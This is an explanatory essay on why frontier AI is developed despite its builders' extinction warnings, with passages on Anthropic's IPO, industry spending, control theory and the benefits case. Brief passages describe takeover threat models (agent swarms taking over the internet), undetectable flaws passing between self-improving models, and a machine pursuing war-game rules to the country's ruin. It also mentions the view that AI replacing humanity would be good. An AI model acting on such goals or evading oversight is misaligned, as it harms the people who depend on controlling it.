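# Why AI Is Built Despite Its Dangers, and the Case for Minds Better Than Ours

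## What is being built, and what its builders say about the danger

Frontier artificial intelligence is the most capable AI that exists at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop it and sell access to it through chatbots and through services that other firms build into their own software. The chief executives of these three companies have signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction. All three companies still build it, and the industry's investors and cloud-computing firms now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it.

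### The terms

An AI *model* is a program built around a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers train the function instead of writing its rules by hand. They run text and other data through it, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the function predicts the data well. Engineers call this stage *pretraining*. Further training shapes how the model answers questions and carries out tasks. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

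Most of the hopes and fears about these models concern two abilities. *Modelling capacity* is the ability to represent how part of the world works and predict what will happen in it. *Decision capacity* is the ability to choose among actions by their predicted results. Forecasting a flood takes modelling capacity, and choosing which towns to evacuate takes decision capacity as well. That choice also requires a view of how to weigh lives against cost and disruption, which a forecast does not provide.

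*Tool AI* answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals of its own. An *agent* pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. The same model can serve as a tool when someone asks it to explain a tax form and as an agent when someone gives it the passwords and tells it to file the return. A person reads a tool's answer before acting on it, but an agent may make a mistake before anyone checks its work.

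*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for either.

*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. It is difficult partly because engineers train for behaviour that looks right to them, and they cannot yet predict from the numbers inside a model what it will do in situations its training didn't cover. Aligning a superintelligence would be harder still, because the people checking its work would understand that work less well than it did.

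An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which people survive but never again control their own future would count as such a loss.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It is a matter of degree, and Anthropic already uses AI in its research, but the process does not yet run without people. If AI did more of the work, the pace of progress would depend less on the number of human researchers. Anthropic described two dangers to prospective investors in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A flaw in one model could pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

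### What the builders have said

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They agreed, in Down To Earth's paraphrase, that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability of extinction and does not commit its signatories to any particular remedy.

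At an Axios conference in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That figure includes bad outcomes other than extinction.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the people who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives who choose sober words for the press express fear in private.

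Coxon also discussed why anyone who believed this would carry on. In his account, many people at OpenAI have not grasped what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Coxon called this a *race*, which here means a contest in which the advantage of being first is so great that rivals accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

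Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, replied publicly within hours that Coxon was right. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Anthropic was trying its best, he wrote, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

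Coxon made the same distinction when he spoke to CNN. In the interview, as reported in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said the worst that current models could do was hack into something and perhaps do great damage to infrastructure. Both men's estimates are about systems that nobody has yet built, and they depend on how soon such systems arrive and whether anyone can align them by then. Neither man claimed that the models on sale in 2026 could kill everyone.

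Their claims differ slightly. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, and he was reporting what he thought his colleagues believed, without giving a probability. Hubinger's period runs to about 2036, and the probability is his own estimate. Neither his 10% nor Amodei's 25% is based on an observed frequency, because nothing comparable has ever happened. Both are personal estimates by people who know the technology well, and a reader may reasonably doubt whether that knowledge makes anyone good at forecasting such an event.

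It is harder to doubt that Coxon, at least, sincerely holds these beliefs. He left Anthropic after four months, and none of his shares would have become his until he had worked there for six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. So he gave up money to leave when he did, and he had none to gain from talking up the company's power. His short stay also limits what he can have seen there. He said in the same interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that pressure would make it cut corners later. Hundreds of other AI employees also wanted a slower pace and had signed a call for one in July, according to Down To Earth.

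Anthropic also warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its first public sale of shares. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlights a less dramatic admission that bears more directly on why AI is built despite its dangers. The company says its success depends largely on building the best models, whose capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

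A prospectus is weak evidence of what anyone expects, because companies have legal reasons to list every hazard they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list is still long, filling 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of somewhat more than 250 for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In a letter in the same prospectus, Anthropic's founders wrote that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself" and that anything so powerful can serve ill as well as good.

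### How fast the models have improved

Scores on one test give an idea of how fast AI is improving. In November 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search would not give away the answers. Their best system built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 39% right, while people who held or were working towards doctorates in the relevant field got 65%. Ten months later OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten doctoral experts on a subset of the questions. Exam scores reveal little about how an agent behaves, so for that the public has to rely more on insiders' reports. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. Mint reported that in the same month Amodei, who sells AI models and sees them before the public does, warned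 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

### Revenue, share sales and spending

Anthropic's prospectus contains the most reliable public figures on what a frontier developer earns. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. In the first six months of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, more than three times the total for 2025. The company recorded a net loss of $80 billion for those six months, and press accounts disagree about the cause. It has committed to spend more than $70 billion on computing power over the next twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030. Mills reported that some of these agreements require Anthropic to make minimum payments regardless of demand for its products.

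No comparable document exists for OpenAI, which is still a private company. Altman has said it delayed its own listing to address safety concerns. Press figures for OpenAI's revenue are often run rates, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, and some come from unnamed sources. These figures are less trustworthy than those for which a company is accountable to a regulator.

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering at $83 a share. The offering consisted of 980 million shares, about 24 million of them sold by existing holders. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*; SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than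 $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

Amodei used the occasion to repeat the company's position on both the benefits and the dangers of AI. He spoke of his father, who died of a disease that later became curable, and of what AI might do for medicine. He also promised *pacing*, which means slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In remarks that appear in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

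Larger firms do much of the physical building. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent) build data centres both for their own use and to rent computing power to AI developers, while Meta builds for its own products. Most of the four firms' capital spending now goes to AI, though it also covers warehouses and other things. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the guidance they gave investors at the end of October. For 2026, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total, $720–740 billion, is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

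Investors are less sure than the firms that the firms will recover the money they are spending. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, but its shares fell almost 13% in a day because total revenue and earnings missed expectations. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded what the company could supply.

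### Why go on, and who objects

Some people who want the work to continue argue that AI with a greater ability to model the world and make decisions would give people better tools and help governments, courts and firms make fewer bad mistakes. Others think the gains in prosperity, cures for disease and new knowledge would justify a good deal of risk. Many people inside the companies reason that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so careful developers should get there before careless ones. A related argument is that nobody can learn to make such systems safe without building them. Those who hold the *successor view* think it would be acceptable or even good for better artificial minds to replace humanity.

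Some critics agree that these attractions are powerful and think that is why the dangers are so hard to avoid. Others deny that anything makes building AI necessary, and attribute the feeling that it must happen to culture and particular people's choices.

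## What more capacity to model and decide does for institutions and tools

Supporters' most general argument for building AI is that almost every institution and tool could work better if machines cheaply supplied the capacity to model and decide. Controlling anything, whether a hospital, a railway or a power grid, requires predicting what would follow from each available choice and then choosing. Until recently, almost all of this was done by people, who are slow to train and impossible to copy. A doctor needs more than twenty years of schooling, sees one patient at a time and takes most of what she has learned with her when she retires. People made versions of this argument decades ago, when computers could barely play draughts, and part of it is mathematical.

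### Why control takes a model

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the name cybernetics, from the Greek word for a steersman, to the study of control in machines, animals and societies. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he treated control as a kind of communication. An order to a person or a machine is a message, and whoever gives it needs a message back to know whether it was understood and obeyed. A head office therefore does not control its branches if it never hears what became of its instructions.

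Feedback of this sort can work without prediction, but it acts only after an error has occurred. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. Nerves in its skin also detect cold air and trigger this heating before its temperature drops. A regulator that responds to causes in this way can in principle prevent errors entirely, which is impossible for one that has to wait for them.

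Conant and Ashby then proved that a certain kind of regulator must be a model of what it regulates. In their set-up, a system is in each of its possible states with some probability. The regulator responds to the state with an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator does well if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always happens and grows as outcomes spread out.

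The proof starts with a regulator that, in one state of the system, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Moving a little probability from the less common outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not the best possible. The best regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each state. If several actions produce that outcome, it can drop all but one of them. The result is a fixed rule that gives one action for each state, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

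Their title overstates this result. They acknowledge that it covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and that others may do equally well without being models. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, since a heating system that held a house at exactly 5°C all winter would score perfectly. The weakest point is the word "model", since the rule may assign the same action to every state, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out. If keeping the lid shut is always the best way to keep a box's contents in, the perfect regulator does that and needs no information about the contents. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem rests on premises that real settings are very unlikely to meet. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a looser version, in which an observer can always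 interpret a good regulator as holding and updating beliefs about its environment, though those beliefs need not be accurate.

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved something closer to what the old title claimed. Their result applies to an agent of any design, as long as its success rate on every goal of at most n steps falls short of the best possible agent's by no more than a fraction δ. Anyone who can watch such an agent choose can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. The observer offers the agent a series of either-or goals, and each choice shows which of the two the agent is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices give an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

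For an even chance (P = 0.5) and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.05 if it can handle 201. An agent that plans further ahead must have a more accurate model. The same paper also proves that agents that aim only at the next moment don't need a model. In a test on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model was more accurate when the agent could handle longer goals, even though the agent failed completely at some of them.

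The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which no government or firm does. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers the case of an agent that observes only its own history and must keep what it knows about the world in memory. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that agents that keep performing well when conditions change must have learned at least roughly what causes what.

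Applying these theorems to institutions is an analogy, though a reasonable one. A tax office that only processes the form in front of it can get by with rules, while a central bank that wants low inflation in two years needs a model of how the economy works. The theorems show that an agent that succeeds at long tasks must have a good model, but they don't show that an agent with a good model will succeed, since it may plan badly or pursue the wrong thing.

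### How institutions have managed with little of it

The American sociologist James Beniger wrote a history of this shortage in *The Control Revolution* (1986). He argued that steam power sped up factories and transport until their owners could no longer keep track of them. Railways had this problem first. After two trains of the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on in 1841, killing two people, the company set fixed lines of responsibility and required regular reports. Beniger saw the telegraph, standard forms, punched-card machines and computers as further responses to the same problem. On this account, a bureaucracy is a machine for processing information, with people as its parts. That explains a good deal, but firms also adopted files and forms for other reasons, such as disciplining their workers.

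No head office can take in everything that happens in its branches, so it relies on summaries that discard most of the detail. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares markets, bureaucracies and AI as systems that produce such summaries. A buyer can tell from the price that tin has become scarce without knowing that a mine has flooded. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this was the great merit of prices. Gross domestic product similarly summarizes a country's output, and an election result summarizes millions of opinions. Farrell and colleagues call these summaries lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the original detail from them.

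They count large AI models as the latest member of this family. A language model condenses a huge amount of writing, which people can then rearrange and apply in ways a library catalogue does not allow. By their account, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

Losing detail can be useful. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind present AI, said in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that choosing what to leave out is at the root of science. The ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature without using the position or speed of any molecule. The danger is that the discarded detail turns out to matter. Farrell and colleagues cite the central banks that watched a few key variables before 2008 and paid little attention to housing, where instability was building.

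They also argued in March 2025 that because large models are summaries, it is a mistake to think of them as agents, and making them bigger will not turn them into agents. Fewer people would accept that conclusion now that developers have sold agents built around the same kind of model. But the comparison with markets and bureaucracies still describes well where the models' knowledge comes from.

### What a machine adds

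Once engineers have trained a model, they can run copies of it on thousands of computers, so an organisation with one good AI adviser can have as many as it can pay to run. This is the biggest change from the past, when a bureaucracy could grow only by hiring and training more people.

Machines are also fast and don't get bored. LeCun says that cars that brake automatically when a camera detects an obstacle have cut frontal collisions by 40%. Most drivers can recognise an obstacle, but the braking system works even when the driver isn't looking. A machine can also be more consistent than a person, who may treat identical cases differently before and after lunch.

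Finally, a machine can bring together information that no single person could hold. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, argued that machines would have an advantage over committees here. Committee members have to communicate through speech, which is slow, whereas machines could link up so closely that whether there was one or several would be a matter of definition. He expected them to make useful political and economic suggestions, partly to deal with the overpopulation and unemployment they would cause. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide at a summit to merge.

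Both the hope for a machine that governs and the unease about it were older than that. In December 1948, Father Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's first book on cybernetics in *Le Monde* under a headline about moving "towards the governing machine" (Triclot, 2010). In the subtitle of *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot calls the idea a dystopia from the birth of computing.

Wiener thought speed was dangerous as well as useful. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine no more intelligent than its owner may still act so fast that he understands what it is doing only after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner can stop the machine at any time but lacks the information to know when he should. By the time he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier, unsaleable bottles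 have bankrupted him.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make. Later writers often leave out Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

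The first step is hard to fault, given the definition. The explosion also requires that each improvement make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder, and that new designs be quick to build and test. Good offered no measurement of either. His forecasts were also too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. He opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

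### An office that decides claims

When a machine takes over routine decisions, it can save money by processing each case more cheaply and making fewer mistakes. In a hypothetical office that decides 100,000 insurance or benefit claims a year, staff get 10% of them wrong, each mistake costs $500, and deciding a claim costs $50 in staff time. A machine gets 6% wrong and costs $2 a claim.

| | Staff decide | Machine decides | Saving |
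|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding claims | $5.0m | $0.2m | $4.8m |
| Mistakes | $5.0m (10,000 cases) | $3.0m (6,000 cases) | $2.0m |
| Total | $10.0m | $3.2m | $6.8m |

About 71% of the saving comes from the machine's lower cost and 29% from better decisions. The machine would still save money with an error rate of up to 19.6%, almost double the staff's, because only then would the extra mistakes use up the $4.8 million. If claimants bear the $500 instead of the office, a manager who looks only at his own budget has no financial reason to care about the error rate.

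The sum leaves out several things that the old office provided. Claimants who think a decision is wrong may want a person to review it. If a tenth of claimants ask for a review and each one costs $150, the office spends $1.5 million, more than a fifth of its saving. Someone also has to answer for the decisions. A supervisor can ask a clerk why she refused a claim, and discipline her if the reason is bad. When a machine wrongly refuses a claim, it may be unclear whether the office, the software firm or the developer of the underlying model is at fault.

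The machine's mistakes will also be less varied than the clerks'. Fifty clerks deciding 2,000 claims each will misread different rules in different ways, and eventually one will notice that a colleague is doing something odd. If the machine misreads a rule, it misreads it for every claimant the rule covers. Its 6,000 mistakes might all fall on widows with foreign pensions, and other offices that bought the same system would make the same ones.

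The savings could pay for part of the remedy. For another $0.2 million, or $2 a claim, the office could have a second, differently built system check every decision, and send the disagreements to staff. The office would have to choose to spend the savings this way.

### Measured gains in institutions

Evidence that simple formulas can decide better than experts is older than modern AI. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty comparisons of the two in 1954. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology in which experts and a statistical rule predicted the same kind of thing, such as a diagnosis or whether a patient would improve. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts did substantially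 better in 6–16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. The pattern was the same however experienced the experts were, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

A 10% advantage is modest. Most of the rules in those studies were simple enough for a clerk to apply, so their advantage can't have come from great modelling capacity. Much of it probably came from consistency.

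In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions using records of 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under state law, judges had to consider whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from the charge, criminal record and age, but not race. They estimated that using its predictions to decide whom to release could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

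Nobody knows what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released, and judges may have seen warning signs that the records do not contain. The researchers could get around part of this problem because cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. The algorithm still did better. A second algorithm, trained to imitate the judges, also outperformed them, which suggests that what judges added to the information in the record was mostly noise.

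These were simulations on old cases, and no judge had to follow the algorithm. Real judges can ignore its advice or rely on it too much, and studies of both habits bear on the question of who should have the last word. The task was also unusually well suited to a machine because the law specified one outcome and the courts had recorded it hundreds of thousands of times. Most important government decisions, such as whether to start a war, don't have a single specified outcome or nearly as many past cases to learn from.

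Mediation is a harder test because there is no correct answer to predict. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a mediator built at Google DeepMind and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements intended to win the whole group's support. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose one by a simulated vote. Members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

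The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views moved closer together afterwards, by about eight percentage points on the researchers' measure of agreement. The mediators were untrained participants picked at random, so the study doesn't show that the machine can match a professional. The machine also didn't check facts, and agreeing on a paragraph is easier than agreeing on a budget. The machine worked from a rough model of what each member would accept, which a human mediator with fifty groups to look after could not have kept in mind.

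### Better tools

The clearest measured results for tools come from computing, where a machine can test a new design in minutes. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs. A person supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and the system tests each new version and starts the next round from the best ones.

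*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google used the system of that name. One task was to assign jobs to machines in the company's data centres, where a computer may run out of memory while most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short rule that recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which is a large amount given how much Google's parent spends on data centres. When the paper appeared, Google had been using the rule for more than a year, and engineers liked it partly because they could read it.

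AlphaEvolve also sped up a piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is an instance of the process Good described, in which a machine improves the production of its own successors. The gain is much too small to count as an explosion. All these figures come from Google, and outsiders cannot check its data centres. The system's mathematical results are easier to verify. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had relied on since 1969.

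In 2026, LeCun described the same move from prediction to design. If a model can predict the results of actions, an engineer can specify a desired result and have a computer use the model to search for the actions that would produce it. Predicting the shapes of proteins was a major advance, he said, and the next step is to design proteins with particular properties. He hoped for the same with batteries and catalysts. But the models that work well for proteins are specialised, and he doubted that language models alone can plan like this, because they do not search for the best answer. AlphaEvolve works around this weakness by adding a search and a test outside the language model.

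Its success therefore depends on how well the test measures what people want. Google could measure idle processors exactly and wanted fewer of them. When the match is only rough, a better search may make things worse. Wiener worried about a learning machine that trained on war games to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a course that won under those rules but destroyed the country.

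### When the trouble is not a poor model

Many institutions fail even though people in them know what is wrong. A ministry may refuse valid claims because it wants to spend less, and a more accurate model of claimants would help it refuse the ones least likely to complain. Farrell and colleagues mention carbon emissions, which markets leave out of prices. Economists have long known the remedy, a carbon tax, but a state has to impose it against the wishes of those who would pay. If most failures are like this, more modelling capacity will do less for institutions than its supporters expect.

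A different difficulty is that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local and fleeting, and never reaches a planner, as Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). His examples include a shipper's knowledge of which vessel is leaving half empty. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the anthropologist James Scott, describes governments that simplified a society to manage it and then damaged what their categories left out. His first example is the German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce because they were counting only timber. The first crop grew well, but later ones declined because the cleared undergrowth and dead wood had been feeding the soil.

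Supporters of AI have a fair reply to Hayek and Scott. The old planners had to reduce the world to forms and tables, while a language model can read a forester's notebook. Hayek objected to concentrating decisions, but the modelling doesn't have to be done centrally. If advice costs $2, the shipper can buy it as well as the planner. The reply works less well for knowledge that nobody ever writes down. Farrell and colleagues also point out that large models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones, so a general model could do harm by giving confident advice about an unusual forest.

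Conflicting interests are a harder problem. Some conflicts come partly from ignorance of what the other side would accept, and the mediation study modestly supports the hope that machines can reduce that ignorance. Cheap expertise can also strengthen the weaker party. A claimant who could never afford a lawyer might get a competent appeal written for a few dollars, and it would then cost the ministry more to refuse her wrongly.

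That depends on who owns the machines and on whether the ministry has to listen to appeals. Farrell and colleagues expect concentrated ownership to make it easier for the owners of large models to keep the gains. They point out that earlier technologies of this kind became tolerable with the help of other institutions that people had to fight for, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

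## The case from prosperity, health and knowledge

AI's own makers say it may kill everyone. People who accept this danger and still want to go on usually point to large gains, above all cures for disease and an end to mass poverty. Smaller gains, such as a cheaper and more accurate claims office, would hardly justify the risk. The best-known version of this case is Amodei's late-2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what might happen if everything goes right. He calls its predictions guesses.

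### A country of geniuses

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and it can work on a task by itself for days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

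Such a system is an agent, and the forecast depends on that. Amodei says people often misunderstand him as promising a better way to analyse biologists' data, when he means a machine that does nearly everything biologists do, including inventing new methods. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the dangers, repeats this definition, so in his view the system that might cure cancer might also cause a catastrophe.

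How much such a system could achieve depends on what else is in short supply. Economists call the extra output from one more worker or machine its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes applying the same idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, and he doubts that even superintelligent particle physicists would get much further without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are so chaotic that even an enormous increase in computing power makes them predictable only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and fears keep people from using some technologies that work, such as nuclear power. Finally, nothing can get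 around the laws of physics.

He expects clever machines to work around some of these limits over time, for example by finding a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. He therefore rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. In a footnote he applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, which he thinks will probably happen but matter less than people imagine. He gives little reason to think the machines would stay close to the level of a Nobel laureate during the five to ten years his forecast covers. If they went far beyond it, both the benefits and the dangers could be much larger than he describes.

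### Decades of biology in a few years

Amodei's central forecast is that powerful AI would achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology and medicine that would otherwise take 50 to 100. He argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries would come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers.

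He has three reasons for thinking so. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but it took 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes in general. And successful projects often began as afterthoughts, with little money. He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments often fail the first time.

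These reasons are suggestive but fairly weak. Scientists who make one great discovery get better laboratories and students, which would help them make a second even if the first was luck. An idea that took 25 years to find also looks more obvious afterwards than it did at the time, when it was one of thousands that might have been worth trying.

The obvious objection is that new drugs have to go through years of clinical trials. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting so small an effect takes a very large study, because the number of patients needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect. A drug with four times the effect needs about a sixteenth as many patients. The mRNA vaccines against Covid won approval in nine months. But smaller trials aren't always shorter.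 Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease must wait to see who develops it, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts it.

Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and cut both cancer cases and cancer deaths by 95% or more. He also suggests that people might live to 150. He supports some of these predictions by extending past trends, but his arithmetic is loose. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. At that rate, his compressed century of progress would reduce them by only 87%, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but he acknowledges that this was mostly because fewer people died in childhood. Doubling it again would require slowing ageing, and he admits that people might not know within the decade whether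 a treatment had slowed it.

He is less confident about poverty, because corruption and bad government are harder to fix with intelligence than disease is. He hopes that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Income per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20% a year, twice the rate that the fastest-growing East Asian economies reached. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's present income in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so catching up would take the whole decade, and longer if the population grows. He sees no strong reason to think that AI would favour peace and democracy.

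### Living standards, knowledge and abundance

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sets out a plan for preventing severe harm from AGI and also lists the benefits. They expect AGI to raise living standards through faster innovation and better schools and healthcare. One estimate they cite is that society gains at least $4, and plausibly more than $20, for every dollar spent on research and development, so making research cheaper would be worth a great deal.

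Even before the pandemic, an estimated 57% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read a simple text. If every child learned basic skills, global output in 2100 would be 56% higher than it is otherwise likely to be. AI tutors would contribute only part of that gain, because children also need to be in school and well enough to learn.

The second benefit is knowledge. Many copies of an AGI system could work on different problems at once and draw on the literature of whole fields. Shah and colleagues give the early example of an AI system that predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. Researchers still have to make these crystals and test whether they are useful.

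They also expect AGI to lower barriers to innovation, so that individuals and small organisations could attempt problems that now require a large institution. This would help people with bad intentions too, and much of the plan is about stopping them.

Shah and colleagues believe that the benefits of AGI outweigh its risks, "provided appropriate precautionary measures are taken". They observe that never building AGI would avoid its harms but also give up its benefits, and they want significant evidence before anyone makes that choice. Someone more worried about the risks would ask for significant evidence before building AGI. Shah and colleagues don't estimate the probability of disaster or weigh it against the benefits, as others have tried to do. Their conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that precautions nobody has yet perfected will work, and they describe their own safety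 methods as a research agenda with many open problems.

OpenAI's leaders talk more about abundance. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compared AI to electricity reaching an American country town in the 1920s, where it first replaced hand pumps and washtubs and later made many other things possible. They want to make advanced AI "abundant, affordable, safe" and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They also say that the technology could concentrate power and that automating everything would be dangerous.

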